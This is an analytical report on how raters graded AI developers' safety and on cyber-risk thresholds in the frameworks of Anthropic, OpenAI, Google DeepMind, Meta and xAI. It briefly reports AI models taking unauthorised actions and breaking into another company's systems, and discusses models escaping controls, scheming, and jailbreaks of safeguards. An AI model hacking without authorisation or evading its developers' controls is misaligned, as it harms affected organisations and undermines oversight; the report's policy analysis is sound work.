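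For cyber, the weakening matters most at companies that have a cyber threshold. OpenAI may lower its safeguards for hacking, as well as for biology, in response to a competitor's release if it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remains more protective than the competitor. The change to Anthropic's RSP had no such effect on hacking, because the earlier promise had never been tied to a cyber threshold.

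Overall, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). The Institute prints OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C is consistent with the other grades, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

The companies gave their input mainly through the survey, which they answered before the grading. Google DeepMind, for instance, said it had fully implemented everything in its latest framework. The Institute says it cannot check such claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It publishes no company responses to the grades.

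### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI Lab Watch*, his newsletter, announced the current scorecard on 26 May 2025. It replaced an older one and covers seven companies. He lists actions that he thinks AI companies should take, scores each company on them from public information, and weights the results by how much each category matters for safety and how much the evidence reveals. These are the weights and scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) gave for four of the companies on 13 July 2025:

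| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing harm from scheming models | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
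| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** |

xAI and Microsoft scored 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

This scorecard also has no separate category for hacking. Hacking could affect the grades for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, and misuse prevention, which covers safeguards against catastrophic misuse. The "extreme security" category concerns the theft of a company's models by the most capable state hackers, so a company could do well there and still sell a model that hacks into hospitals' systems.

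Misuse prevention has little effect on the total scores. Anthropic scored highest in the category, at 12%, which added 1.4 points to its total of 27. If hacking made up half of the category, it would account for less than one point of that total.

Stein-Perlman says he endorses the words more than the numbers, and calls the weights and many of the scores judgement calls. In the discussion under his *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), one reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers convey real information and that he knew of no better substitute.

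The scorecard is also old. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute said the scorecard was last updated on 15 September 2025, before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the RSP and Mythos. It is now best read as a record of how one informed critic saw the companies in mid-2025. His written criticisms of particular companies are more specific about cyber than his scores.

### Why the raters disagree

The three raters agree that Anthropic is first, but not on much below that.

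| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Index, summer 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree most about Meta. SaferAI rated Meta's framework one point above Google DeepMind's, while AI Lab Watch scored Meta 16 points below Google DeepMind. Under AI Lab Watch's weights, Google DeepMind's lead in risk assessment accounts for 7.6 of those points and its lead in safety research for another 3.9, together about 70% of the gap. SaferAI's criteria include neither testing nor research.

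The Index supports this explanation. In summer 2025, Google DeepMind was well ahead of Meta overall, but the panel gave both companies a D+ for their frameworks. In summer 2026, their framework grades were one step apart, at C and C-. The two companies get similar grades when graders look only at the documents, and the gap widens when graders also count what the companies have done.

The order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reverses between the two ratings, for similar reasons. SaferAI scores OpenAI 13 points higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch scores it four points lower because of its lower marks for research, planning and scheming. On risk assessment, the category closest to cyber testing, AI Lab Watch scores OpenAI slightly higher.

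The raters share material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence for its 2026 framework grades, though the panel did the scoring. In the existential-safety domain, the Institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. If SaferAI had overlooked something in a framework, the panel might well have overlooked it too.

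### Using the grades to judge cyber

A company's overall grade depends very little on how it handles cyber risk. The framework domain is a sixth of the total. If the 2026 panel had lowered Anthropic's framework grade by a whole letter, from B- to C-, because the RSP lacks a cyber threshold, Anthropic's overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.49, still well ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. To lose first place over its framework alone, Anthropic would have had to drop about 2.3 grade points in that domain, roughly the distance from a B- to an F.

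That is reasonable for an index meant to cover everything from privacy to military contracts, but someone choosing between companies on cyber grounds, such as a hospital or a regulator, should not treat a C+ as better than a C. A very low grade is more useful because it usually means the company has published too little for anyone to judge its cyber work.

For the better-graded companies, the evidence sheets are more informative than the grades. They list which model the company tested, whether outsiders also tested it, and the result alongside any threshold the company had. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had a C+ for risk assessment, but the sheets showed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against hacking before it could release GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's RSP required none for Opus 4.7.

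## Why was Anthropic criticised for having no cyber threshold, and what did it reply?

Anthropic's critics said less about hacking than one might expect, given that its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for it. In October 2024, when Anthropic put hacking on a watch list instead of setting a threshold, they argued mostly about whether the whole policy had become vaguer. In February 2026, when Anthropic deleted the watch list, they argued mostly about its promise to pause. The few who mentioned hacking wanted better reasons. Anthropic had explained in 2024 why it was not setting a threshold yet, but it did not explain in the new policy why it deleted the watch list.

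### How the wording changed

Anthropic came closest to giving hacking its own threshold in version 2.0 of the RSP, when it stopped citing hacking as an example of catastrophic misuse and put it on a list of abilities that needed more study.

Anthropic kept the list in version 2.1. Its examples of Cyber Operations were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic thought such abilities might call for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter safeguards it required for its first weapons threshold. It also said it would consider a staged release for models with advanced hacking ability, or different levels of access for different customers. It planned to work out the threshold and the safeguards in "a future iteration of this policy".

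Anthropic treated hacking differently from weapons because it thought AI might also improve defences against hacking. The skill that helps an attacker find a software flaw can also help the software's maintainers find it and fix it. By contrast, a model that helps amateurs build a biological weapon could greatly increase the number of people able to do that kind of damage, and Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Anthropic said it had chosen its priorities with the help of commissioned research, forecasters and outside experts, but it did not name the reports or the people.

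Version 2.2 changed only which insiders the company had to guard against. Version 3.0 was the first major revision since the watch list appeared, and in it Anthropic deleted the cyber category without having set a threshold. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic describes several earlier changes at length, but it calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic said its general aims were to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

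Anthropic has since adjusted its thresholds for other risks. It clarified the automated research threshold in April 2026, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and revised the automated research threshold again in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the recent changes to the RSP under five headings, none of them about hacking. The December update to the policy page did not add a newer version of the RSP.

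Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover at least the four rows in the policy's table of thresholds. None of these is about hacking, though Anthropic can choose to include it. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but this applies to risks from misalignment and automated research, so a sudden jump in hacking ability would not trigger it.

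Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs no more. That promise covers Anthropic's "prioritized risks", which probably exclude hacking because no row of the table mentions it. If OpenAI built much better protections against hacking, the RSP would probably not require Anthropic to try to match them.

One passage does cover hacking indirectly. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That harm would include a catastrophic cyberattack. But this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and it applies only to models far more capable than those a cyber threshold would need to cover.

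Heron, the imaginary model that took over a practice network in six runs out of ten, illustrates the practical difference. Under version 2.1, Anthropic would have had to test Heron's hacking at some point and document any notable results, but version 3.4 requires neither.

### What the critics objected to

When version 2.0 came out, SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced defined thresholds with descriptions, using autonomy as its example. In version 1.0, Anthropic counted a model as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks. In version 2.0, Anthropic instead asked whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress, and would judge this from whatever evidence it had gathered. Another critic complained that Anthropic had downgraded self-replication from a threshold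 to a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but no automatic safeguards.

Hacking had likewise gone from a possible trigger for safeguards to a subject for study. But the argument was mostly about autonomy and the security of model weights, perhaps because the cyber tests for version 1.0 had never been written, so there was no numerical threshold to remove. Stein-Perlman's complaints were about procedure. For instance, he pointed out that Anthropic promised to check its models "routinely" without defining the word, so a full round of tests might not begin within six months.

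Anthropic's staff answered some of these complaints in online discussions. One employee who worked on the update conceded some tests had significantly underestimated what the models could do, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing would not have changed the result. Another responded to calls for independent audits by saying no outside organisation could yet carry them out. A member of METR's staff disagreed, and thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity.

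None of these replies was about hacking, and the first could not have worked for hacking. A company can excuse an imperfect test by arguing that its model is far below a threshold, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's new 2026 policy had dropped references to cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks, without explaining why. They suggested that Anthropic might now think these risks unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. They added in a footnote that cyber operations had never been a formal category in the old policy, only a capability under assessment.

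Williams and Freund gave the subject two sentences and that footnote. Their article then lists six reasons for concern about version 3.0, none of them about hacking. The two most relevant to a cyber threshold are that Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on its competitors, and that it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it, because they valued the new Risk Reports and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that nobody would follow.

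That argument makes sense for the promise to pause, which could have been extremely expensive to keep. It is harder to apply to the watch list, which committed Anthropic only to studying hacking. The company kept testing its models for hacking after it deleted the promise.

By late 2026 Anthropic's loudest critics had turned to other issues. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. SaferAI's request for published reasoning therefore remains the most direct criticism of how the RSP treated hacking, although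 it lowered Anthropic's score only slightly.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic has given only two reasons specific to hacking for having no cyber threshold, both in version 2: the right threshold was not yet clear, and defenders might benefit too. The first reason was reasonable in 2024 but weaker by January 2026, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had cyber thresholds of some kind and Anthropic could have adapted one of them.

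Some evidence supports the point about defenders. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) said that defenders had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The figure does not show how many of these flaws the software's maintainers have fixed, or how many others attackers have found with similar models. Defenders also need time to write a fix and get users to install it, while attackers can exploit a flaw at once. To benefit more than attackers, defenders probably need access to the model first, and a cyber threshold is one way to guarantee that.

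Anthropic's other reasons apply to the whole policy. The most relevant is its definition of catastrophic risk. A footnote in version 3.0, repeated in version 3.4, defines the term as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Even a ransomware attack that shut down hundreds of hospitals might not meet that definition.

This fits the explanation that Williams and Freund suggested, which would also account for why Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons at the same time. The row for novel chemical and biological weapons also supports it, since Anthropic now limits that row to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The severity of the harm is therefore a plausible reason for the deletion, although Anthropic did not give it.

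This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said a few months later. In June 2026 the company published a policy proposal that names offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks. The same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models were now strategically important to nations and the world. He expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps serious risks from autonomous AI soon after, making hacking the earliest of the dangers he was asking governments to act on.

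The RSP's later changelogs do not explain why hacking is serious enough for Anthropic's proposal to lawmakers but not for the RSP. A company can define catastrophe more strictly in its own policy than in a proposed law, which has to cover many developers and may reasonably start at a lower level of harm, but someone who reads both documents would still want to know the reason for the difference.

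Anthropic also says that it keeps the RSP focused on the risks it prioritises most and deals with legal duties elsewhere. Its compliance framework of March 2026 does cover hacking, with two cyber levels. But the split between the two documents does not explain why the voluntary policy omits hacking, since that policy covers biological weapons even though the law covers them too. Moving a risk out of the RSP also removes it from the RSP's checks. For example, about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the procedures in "this policy", and that review would not extend to promises in a separate document.

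Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that people who distrust AI companies want to bind them as tightly as possible, but argues that AI changes quickly and a company can end up bound to commitments that no longer help safety. It may then work on the wrong problems, or follow the letter of a rule while losing sight of its purpose. He wants it to be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, without making every change hard.

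Karnofsky has a point about cyber thresholds. A developer that had tied one to capture-the-flag scores in 2024 would now be committed to a test that the best models nearly always pass. But the watch list had no fixed test or safeguard that could go out of date, so Anthropic could have kept it and lost almost no flexibility.

Anthropic's last general argument is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence. Williams and Freund add that under the old policy Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Both arguments are reasons to avoid an expensive automatic response, but not to stop promising to test.

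| Anthropic's argument | About hacking or general? | Does it explain having no threshold? | Does it explain deleting the watch list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right threshold is unclear | Hacking | Yes in 2024, less so by 2026 | No, it was a reason to keep studying |
| Defenders may benefit too | Hacking | Partly | No, for the same reason |
| The RSP covers only the most severe harms | General | Yes, if hacking falls short of them | Yes, on the same condition |
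| Other documents deal with legal duties | General | Partly | Partly |
| Rigid promises go out of date | General | Partly | No |
| One company cannot hold back alone | General | Partly | No |

Only the argument from severity would fully explain both decisions, but it is also the argument that Anthropic's own statements about Mythos most undermine.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

The first serious test of the deletion came about two months later, in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

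No threshold in the RSP could have required this, because none covered hacking. A supporter of Anthropic's approach can fairly say that the company saw a danger, gave up sales, and chose a response that suited the problem. That response gave defenders a head start. A rule written in 2024 might have required something less useful, and companies with cyber thresholds have not necessarily been more careful.

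The size of the danger is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Readers could therefore think Anthropic was too cautious or not cautious enough. Because the RSP has no published cyber threshold, they cannot settle this by comparing the model with a level of ability that Anthropic had named in advance.

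When Anthropic imposed the restriction in April, its voluntary policy had no cyber threshold, but its compliance framework, published the month before, had two cyber levels. The restriction therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic can manage without thresholds.

On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it added safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. In about two months, the company had gone from judging this class of model too dangerous for general sale to selling one with added safeguards.

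The new safeguards may well have justified that, but outsiders can't use the RSP to judge them because it sets no standard for protections against hacking. It does set one for biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen users' requests and the model's answers.

The company's published goals have the same gap. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching the combined success at finding jailbreaks of all participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, ahead of schedule. The goal covered only filters for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged its success against bounties for its biological filters. It could have met the goal without learning how easily someone could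 get past its protections against hacking.

### The pauses later in 2026

Anthropic held models back several more times that year, and the reasons differ in ways that matter here.

Anthropic's first pause followed hacking by its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

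A typical cyber threshold might not have prevented these incidents. Most thresholds address outsiders misusing a released model, but here the company had switched off the safeguards itself to measure what the model could do. A threshold would have helped only if it also required secure testing conditions. The closest example is OpenAI's Critical level, which calls for safeguards during development but applies only to extremely capable models.

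Anthropic was evidently able to write down criteria that its teams had to meet before the reassignments ended, and to hold up work until they had met them. It did so after something had gone wrong, whereas a threshold makes a company do this beforehand.

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay, but press reports differed on what was delayed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also described a delay to training, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a delay to a model's release.

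Johnson seems to have merged separate decisions. The six weeks applied to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain. In another passage of the essay, which Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

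Anthropic delayed training for time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. The delay has little to do with a cyber threshold, because protecting a model from theft is a different problem from limiting what it can do for hackers who are allowed to use it. Anthropic did not say it had found the next model's hacking ability too high, and it could not have measured that ability before training the model.

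The release pause is more relevant. Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It is unclear from the quotation which kinds of misuse he meant, though Johnson's article links the delay to hacking. If the filters included those for hacking, Anthropic was holding its models to a cyber standard that does not appear in its RSP. Customers and critics knew the models were delayed but couldn't tell what standard the filters had to meet.

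That same weekend, Nolan reported rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken. Under the old watch list, outsiders could have pointed to a promise to document notable results about hacking, but the RSP no longer contains such a promise.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, lists both cyberattacks and biological weapons as misuses that depend on what safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them. Of the two, the RSP commits Anthropic to safeguards only for biological weapons. Amodei also asked for laws on risk assessment, outside testing and the pace of development. Ortutay reported that his suggestions included blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds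 unless safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic does not object to thresholds, but it thinks they work best when they bind every developer, which is consistent with its argument about competition. This position also addresses a complaint by Williams and Freund, who said in March that a company with this view should push harder for regulation. Yet Anthropic sometimes adopts a measure before all developers have to. It announced that it would try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one, while proposing that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days. It could have done something similar for hacking by setting a modest threshold for itself and proposing a stricter one for the industry.

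The November delay also gives a little evidence about how investors react when a company acts alone. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors do not appear to have punished the company for the six-week delay, though one morning's trading proves very little and they may have been reacting to something else.

### What a threshold would have changed

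Anthropic had said that the abilities on its watch list might require ASL-3 safeguards. If it had kept its version 2 rules and decided in 2025 that they did, Mythos Preview would very probably have crossed the threshold for those safeguards.

Those rules might have led to much the same result in April. They allowed Anthropic to give a model to sufficiently trusted users as long as it controlled their access and monitored what they did. It could not offer the model to everyone until its safeguards had passed intensive red teaming. Project Glasswing, the response Anthropic chose, was close to this arrangement, which weakens the case that a cyber threshold would have prevented the company from responding as it saw fit.

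A cyber threshold also would not have done much to secure the model weights, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place for biological and chemical weapons risks and promises in version 3 to maintain them. Williams and Freund explain that the commitments attached to a threshold had a loophole in version 2, where a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections.

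A cyber threshold would have mattered most for the decision in June to lift the restrictions and put Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic would first have had to assess whether its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model for hacking, have its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the result, and publish the key evidence with sensitive details removed. It may have done much of this anyway, but the RSP did not require it to.

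## What faults did critics find in cyber thresholds that did exist?

Critics also faulted developers that set or proposed cyber thresholds. xAI published draft limits for hacking tests and then dropped them. Critics thought Meta's threshold was too high, and that Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's were worded so loosely that each company could decide for itself when a model had crossed one. A watchdog also accused OpenAI of ignoring a requirement that came with its High level. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a new model might have reached its Critical level, which tested its promise to halt development.

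| Developer | Threshold | Complaint | How well the complaint holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Example limits on two hacking tests | Withdrawn | Well, though the limits never took effect |
| Meta | Outcomes a model must not "uniquely enable" | Too high, and vague | Well for stopping development, less so for release |
| Google DeepMind | One level, with an early warning below it | Vague, with an open-ended response | Well, though a warning should not trigger everything |
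| OpenAI | High | Not followed | Unproven, because the wording is disputed |
| OpenAI | Critical | Vague, and perhaps not followed | Well on wording, uncertain on conduct |

### xAI's withdrawn limits

In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework with example limits of 30% on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and 50% on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test. It printed each limit as "X%" with the example beside it, and said it would choose the real numbers in a later version. It planned to publish an update within three months.

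The update took six months, and in it xAI (2025) still named both tests but set no limit for either. Its only numerical limit on misuse covered biology and chemistry. xAI said it was still looking for steps in a cyberattack that it could block, as it had done for biological and chemical weapons.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which has the same date as the new framework, reports the model's scores on both tests.

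| Test | Example limit in the draft | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 30% | 35%, best model as of 2024 | 43% |
| WMDP, cyber questions | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 79% |

Grok 4 was 13 percentage points above the example limit on one test and 29 above it on the other. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out this gap and called the loss of the thresholds the biggest difference between the two documents. It suggested that xAI might have decided these tests could no longer show that a model was safe. xAI did not give this reason, or say what score on any cyber test would indicate danger.

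xAI's draft limits never took effect, and xAI wrote them for future models that were not yet in development, so it does not follow that Grok 4 broke xAI's limits and that xAI then deleted them. AI Lab Watch also cautioned that the limits may have described how a model should perform after xAI had added safeguards. In that case, a very capable model could pass if its refusals kept its score down.

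xAI's draft supports reading the limits as applying to Grok with its safeguards in place. It said that safeguards would be adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". Both limits were also below scores that existing models had reached, and GPT-4 would have failed one of them if they had been limits on raw ability. xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before testing its hacking ability, so the results do not show whether the model would have met the limits in normal use.

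In a comment on *xAI Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, one critic called the example limits for a safeguarded model reasonably low but worried about how xAI would test against them. A developer could give the test puzzles to a model trained to refuse them and declare success when it refused. The critic wanted a capable red team to try to break the safeguards and use the model for harm. The safeguards would be good enough if the team failed, or if breaking them cost so much that the model no longer made an attack cheaper.

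xAI had also left itself an exception. It wrote in the draft that it might release a model with a high risk of some kinds of cyber misuse if the model would help defenders more than attackers. Even so, the draft gave outsiders two numbers to discuss, and the August version gave them none.

Without the limits, xAI's case for Grok 4 relied on outside testers, who had found the model weaker than a human professional at realistic hacking. AI Lab Watch discovered that the first version of the model card named the testers as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August 2025 without announcing the change or updating the card's date of 20 August.

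xAI also removed a paragraph describing the results. According to that paragraph, the Institute had found Grok 4 about as capable at autonomous hacking as other models on the market. It fell short of professionals in a test that required it to chain several exploits with little guidance. AI Lab Watch called the removal "somewhat suspicious" but did not know the reason, and xAI had not replied to its criticism. The Institute may simply not have wanted its name on the card. But readers could no longer tell who had done the test on which xAI relied.

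xAI's other defence was its refusal policy. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful questions, even when users tried common jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a test in which a model carries out harmful tasks step by step with software tools, it complied 14% of the time. Hacking usually takes many steps, so the second figure is probably the better guide.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

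Meta's cyber threshold consists of three outcomes the company wants to prevent: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-maintained software before defenders can fix them; and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

For each outcome, Meta worked out scenarios in which an attacker could cause it and identified the abilities the attacker would need from a model. It considered attackers with and without state backing, and with high or low skill. A model reached the critical level, at which Meta promised to stop development, if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios.

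The argument for outcome-based thresholds is that hacking skill alone is a poor measure of harm, since defenders need the same skill. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described them as a way to allow for such dual uses. A company using such a threshold asks whether its model would make a particular disaster possible, so a model that is only good at finding flaws would not necessarily cross it.

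Critics faulted both the level and the wording of Meta's thresholds. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the threshold for cyber outcomes "seems very high". The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, commended Meta for publishing a framework but objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that it was unclear how to interpret the word "uniquely".

Suppose that Meta has trained Heron, the imaginary model that can take over a well-defended practice network, and a competitor already sells an equally capable model. On a literal reading, Heron does not "uniquely" enable anything, because an attacker could use the competitor's model instead. If the competitor had adopted Meta's wording, it could make the same argument by pointing to Heron, and neither company would have to stop even though both could be contributing to the same danger.

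Human experts cause a similar problem, because skilled hackers already break into well-protected companies. Meta could therefore argue that no model uniquely enables such a break-in. It could avoid that conclusion by asking whether the model lets less skilled people do it, or lets anyone do it automatically and on a much larger scale. The word "automated" in Meta's outcomes suggests that Meta had something like this in mind.

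Meta has a reasonable point about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If attackers can already get an equally good model elsewhere, withholding another may protect nobody. But the argument is weaker when the competitor's model has strong safeguards, or when several companies are about to release similar models and each is waiting to see what the others do.

The objection to the word "uniquely" mainly concerns Meta's promise to stop development. The word mattered less for release, because Meta had a lower level, high risk, for models that gave significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it, and it promised to reduce that risk before releasing such a model. In a newer framework, Meta asks instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which a model can do even if a competitor's model would too.

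The Center for AI Policy also thought it strange that Meta covered only misuse by people and not what AI agents might do by themselves. This seemed a minor point in 2025 but much more important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company without a malicious user telling them to.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold and an early-warning mark below it. The warning should give the company time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. According to the AI Safety Index's evidence sheets, Gemini 3.1 Pro was between the two.

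In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind promised to draw up a response plan when a model set off a warning, but it did not say in advance what the plan would contain. A plan might include strict new safeguards or only more frequent tests. An outsider who learns that Gemini has set off a warning therefore cannot tell what Google DeepMind must do.

OpenAI has used similar evidence differently. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that the model had passed all its "canary" thresholds, which are test results that serve as a warning. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. Google DeepMind, by contrast, can count a model as below the threshold even after it sets off the warning.

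Google DeepMind's approach gives it less reason to set its early warning too high. A useful warning will sometimes go off for models that are not dangerous, and a company that had to apply its strictest safeguards every time would be tempted to raise the level that triggers it. A fixed minimum response would avoid most of that problem. For instance, Google DeepMind could promise to test the model again within a set time and publish its reasons for classifying it as below the threshold.

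SaferAI found the wording of Google DeepMind's cyber threshold too vague. The wording leaves the company as much room to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold as it has to choose a response to the warning that comes before it.

### OpenAI's High level and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in cyber risk if it removes bottlenecks in large-scale hacking. OpenAI must protect such a model against misuse before release and must secure the model itself. Before using it on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acts against its developers' intentions.

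GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. It completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios (80%) on imitation networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. It also scored 90% on a test of exploiting flaws in web applications. OpenAI cautioned that its imitation networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's response that it needed those safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy.

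The Preparedness Framework partly supports both sides. The critics can cite its list of safeguards for High cyber models, which requires protection against misalignment without stating any further condition. But in explaining the risk beside that list, OpenAI wrote that such models could escape its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which supports the company's position. A separate table also links long-range autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards.

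OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed these safeguards. It said it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model, which is a fair criticism whichever reading is right.

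That reading mattered because OpenAI had not built all the safeguards the stricter one would require. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this did not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal use. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI had probably not met its own standard.

The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to complete something like a cyberattack without human direction, so this failure helps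 OpenAI's case.

OpenAI's use of two different standards of proof is harder to defend. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule out that level. For autonomy, it relied on the model not having shown the ability in tests that OpenAI itself considered incomplete. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading.

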